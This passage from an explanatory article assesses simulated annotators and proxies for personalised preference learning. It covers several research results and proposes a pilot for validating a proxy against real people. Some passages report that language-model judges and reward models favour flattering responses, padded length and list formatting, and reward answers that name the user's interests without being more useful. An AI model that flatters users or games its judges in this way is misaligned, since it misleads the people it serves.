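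In the mathematics results, MaxMin's score was lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, even though the larger minority supplied more labels. SharedRep's score also fell gradually as the minority grew. Differences between training runs may explain these results. If so, the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004 are much too narrow for comparing methods. The design also suits SharedRep, since the two groups in each task share one goal.

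### What makes these tests easy

The experiments above share several properties that real annotators lack:

- The annotators make few or no mistakes. Suppose two equally common groups disagree on half of all pairs, and a model knows both groups' preferences. After ten labels from a person who never slips, it picks the wrong group about 0.05% of the time. If the person gives the other answer on 20% of pairs, it picks the wrong group about 8% of the time.
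- There are only two kinds of people, and everyone in a group wants exactly the same thing, unlike in the demographic groups that Ali and colleagues studied.
- The method knows how many groups there are. In the SharedRep experiments, it also knows who belongs to each.
- One answer can go a long way towards satisfying both groups.
- The rule that made the labels also scores the result. "Great film!" is short and positive, so it would do well on both rules in the original film-review test, but hardly anyone would call it a good review.

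The last property is the hardest to notice because it hides flaws in the proxy. If GPT-4 wrongly predicts what a certain kind of person wants, a chatbot that learns the same error will still score well with GPT-4 as the judge.

Some tests with proxies lack some of these properties. Barreto and colleagues simulated annotators who each like or dislike 13 features of a response, including its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each annotator adds up the features they like, subtracts the ones they dislike, and always chooses the response with the higher total. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible kinds of annotator, and the researchers tested their model on 500 simulated annotators who were absent from training.

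In a second experiment, existing reward models stood in for human annotators. Eight of them labelled one dataset and ten labelled another, and each was used in turn as the new user. Because these models often agreed, the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of them differed from the majority. This filter makes personalisation look more valuable than it would be on ordinary pairs. On the remaining pairs, always predicting the majority's choice would match an average annotator at most 62.5% of the time with eight annotators, or 70% with ten.

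| Proxy | Random error | Kinds of annotator | Number of groups given | Can one answer please everyone? | Who scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin, film reviews | None | 2 | Yes | Yes | The labelling rules |
| MaxMin, GPT-4 | Not measured | 2 | Yes | Partly | GPT-4 |
| SharedRep | None | 2 | Yes, with members | Largely | The labelling rules |
| 13 features | None | 8,192 | No | No | The labelling rule |
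| Reward models | None | 8 or 10 | No | No | The reward model left out of training |

The simulated users in the variational preference learning (VPL) experiments were less varied. Singh and colleagues describe them as a very limited set, such as one user who values helpfulness and one who values honesty. According to Barreto and colleagues, the experiments also tested only users who had appeared in training. Having so few kinds of users evidently did not make the test easy, since VPL predicted only 61.5% of those users' choices on the UltraFeedback dataset and the reward-feature model predicted 61.6%.

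Simulated annotators can also be too hard to predict, for reasons that have little to do with people. After ten examples from a 13-feature annotator, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of new choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance. Ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 1,024 annotators, so they can't identify one of the 8,192 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. The language models were at a further disadvantage because the preferences were arbitrary. They may know that someone who likes practical advice will probably like a clear summary, but that doesn't help them predict someone who likes adverbs and dislikes synonyms for no reason. Past comparisons did help a language model when the annotators were real users of Chatbot Arena. A test with arbitrary preferences can therefore underrate methods that draw on general knowledge of people.

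### From simulated users to real ones

Singh and colleagues tried to make simulated users realistic enough for a chatbot to learn from them and then serve real people. They began with 1,500 short descriptions of people that varied by age, gender and location. Language models wrote questions, several viewpoints on each question and an answer for each viewpoint. The researchers then had a model such as GPT-4o label pairs of answers in the role of each person.

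Many descriptions were too vague to settle a choice. A description that doesn't mention food can't show whether someone prefers a vegan recipe or a steakhouse. In such cases, the language model picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description, so that later labels would be consistent. The researchers also dropped labels that changed when the answers swapped order, and regenerated data when users disagreed too much.

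Adding details reduced the average entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every pair were equally uncertain, the odds of choosing one response over the other would go from about 66–34 to 97–3. At 97–3, a simulated user asked again would repeat 94% of their choices. Real people can be much less consistent, as the repeat labels on divisive comments showed.

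The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to answer new questions after reading a few of a user's choices. They report an 87% win rate over the original model with synthetic users and a 70% win rate with real ones. These figures are not directly comparable because the 87% averages three tasks, including film reviews and explanations for different education levels, while real people took part only in general question answering, which the researchers call Roleplay. The 70% also combines results against two baselines.

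| Comparison on Roleplay | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic users, against the original model | 82.6% |
| Synthetic users, against the original model, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Real people, against the original model | 68.2% |
| Real people, against a model fine-tuned on the same kind of answers | 72.3% |

The win rate was at least 14 points lower with real people on the same task and against the same baseline, but at 68.2% it was still well above 50%. Fifty people answered 11 questions each, and the reported margin of 1.9 points is about one standard error, so the 95% interval is roughly 64% to 72%, or wider if each person's answers tend to go the same way.

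This is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce answers that real people like, but weaker evidence that the chatbot learned their individual tastes. As with the volunteers of Shenfeld and colleagues, nobody saw an answer adapted to somebody else. The researchers also limited the Roleplay questions to topics such as travel and hobbies. They left out questions about values, on which people may differ in ways that are harder to simulate.

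### Language models as judges of what a person wants

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) compared language models with people at each step of personalising an answer. The study used conversations from 47 real chatbot users and five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

In one step, three people and all five models decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a new prompt. Agreement, measured by average Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and 0.30 between models and people. Agreement among simulated annotators is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people.

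Part of the gap arises because the models called facts relevant 40% to 60% of the time, while people did so about 20% of the time. Suppose a person marks 20% of the facts and a model marks 50%, including every fact the person marked. They agree on 70% of the facts, and chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40, the highest possible at those rates. The models' higher rate resembles the offset of a lenient annotator, which a small sample of human labels can correct. Training a small Qwen model on the human labels raised its precision, the share of facts it marked that people also marked, from 27% to 61%.

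When the models used the relevant facts to write answers, the people judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. The models acting as judges gave higher scores than the people did. Several open models rewarded answers that explicitly mentioned the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while the people were indifferent to such phrases. A chatbot trained with these judges might learn to mention the user's interests without making its answers more useful.

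The strongest judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's ratings, while the three people's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If the 0.37 refers to the average of the three people's ratings, a fourth person's ratings would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.44. Disagreement among the people therefore explains much of why the best judges' correlation was low, but it doesn't explain the very low correlations of the open models.

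The three people also had to guess what suited users they had never met. A user might welcome an answer that a stranger considers no better than a generic one, or might find an answer intrusive even though the stranger likes it. The experiment compares two kinds of outside judges, so it cannot show what the users would have chosen.

### Votes on public websites

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared synthetic answers with 1.17 million real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and from Reddit. They ranked the real answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels. They then asked models from the DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama families to write an answer for each level.

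A language model scored every answer for logic, emotional appeal and expression. From these scores, the researchers trained predictors of an answer's level, using either the real answers or the synthetic ones. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual levels, and how often the predictor picked the top answer out of four:

| Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Top answer found |
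|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25.4% |

The predictor trained on synthetic answers found the best real answer about as often as guessing would. When the models aimed for more votes, they added explicit reasoning, but on the websites votes had a slightly negative association with logical structure and a positive one with emotional appeal and memorable expression. If the models raised all three qualities together, a predictor trained on synthetic answers could succeed on them by relying on logic. One trained on real answers would still work on synthetic answers because it relied on emotion and expression.

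The drop from 0.947 to −0.073 overstates the failure, because real votes are hard to predict from the text. In a separate test, a predictor using the same three kinds of scores on real answers had an average rank correlation of 0.36 and found the top answer 43.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 is a fairer target than 0.947, but the synthetic predictor still falls far short of it.

More importantly, votes measure engagement, which depends on who saw an answer and when, as well as on how much readers liked it. When 100 people chose between synthetic and real answers, they preferred to endorse the models' direct answers in 60.4% of pairs, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3%. Language models may be poor at predicting votes but still write answers that many people prefer. The result is a reason to be wary of using synthetic answers to predict popularity, but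 it provides little evidence about whether simulated annotators can predict pairwise comparisons.

### How well length and style predict people's choices

Rule-based proxies usually rely on length or style because a computer can measure them easily. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how much such features affect people and models. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five ways: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs.

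On average, having more of a feature such as length had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. If having more of a feature were a yes-or-no matter, with both outcomes equally common, always picking the response with less of it would match people's choices 56% of the time, and always picking the response with more would match the reward model's 68% of the time. A preference for shorter responses is therefore a weak description of the average person, and the reward model depended on such features far more than people did.

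These pairs deliberately exaggerate some of the features. The long responses contain padding, whereas in ordinary data a longer response often contains more information. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train reward models, when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Reward models can learn a moderate human tendency and apply it too widely. On the artificial pairs, they favoured the list-formatted response 89.5% of the time.

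Averages also hide opposing tastes, and length was the most common cause of disagreement that *Diverging Preferences* identified. A rule that favors shorter responses may therefore represent some people fairly well, but researchers need individual labels to find out how many.

These results are a problem for experiments that use reward models as annotators, because the models chose differently from the human majority on 39.4% of the artificial pairs. All four reward models in the study also learned from the same preference data, so they may share biases that people don't have. When used as judges, the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured flattering responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer judges may have different biases, but researchers would have to measure those biases before using the models to simulate a varied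 population.

### Using a proxy and checking it first

Proxies are most useful for debugging. If a method can't recover two groups with opposite preferences from thousands of perfect labels, something is probably wrong with the code or the starting values. Researchers can then add random errors, shrink one group or give the method the wrong number of groups, and see when it begins to fail. Mukherjee and colleagues found MaxMin's trouble with small minorities this way, without the expense of recruiting annotators.

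The *FSPO* experiment suggests that simulated users can also help train a model before it sees human data. The model first learns to infer preferences from a few choices, and human labels can then correct what it learned about people's tastes. This makes sense when human labels are scarce, but the final test still has to use people.

Before relying on a proxy, a developer could run a pilot with about 50 people:

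1. Have everyone compare the same 40 pairs of responses, then repeat ten of those comparisons after a delay and with the order reversed. Have the proxy's simulated annotators label the same pairs.
2. Compare how often people agree with each other and with themselves, and calculate the same two rates for the simulated annotators.
3. Check how often a simulated annotator's label matches a person's, and compare this with how often another person's label does.
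4. Train the competing methods on proxy labels and rank them. Then fit them to some of the pilot participants' labels, test them on held-out annotators, and see whether the ranking is the same.

The second step can show that a proxy has the right amount of disagreement for the wrong reason. Suppose people agree with one another 65% of the time, and so do simulated annotators, but people repeat only 80% of their own choices while the simulated annotators repeat all of theirs. Stable differences between annotators then explain all the disagreement in the proxy but only 43% of it among people. A personalised model would have much more to learn from the proxy than from the people.

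A developer can correct this by adding errors to the labels. If each label flips with probability f, the agreement rates before and after are related by

2 × (rate after) − 1 = (1 − 2f)² × (2 × (rate before) − 1)

Self-agreement falls from 100% to 80% when f is about 0.11. Those errors would also reduce agreement between simulated annotators from 65% to 59%, so the developer has to make them more alike first. If they agree 75% of the time before the errors, they will agree 65% of the time afterwards, as the real annotators do.

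Matching these two rates doesn't guarantee that the simulated annotators disagree about the same things as people do. A population that splits over adverbs could have the same rates as one that splits over whether a chatbot should give medical advice, so the third and fourth steps compare individual labels and the ranking of methods. If a method performs best on the proxy but worse than a pooled model on the pilot participants, the developer should choose the pooled model or collect more labels from people.
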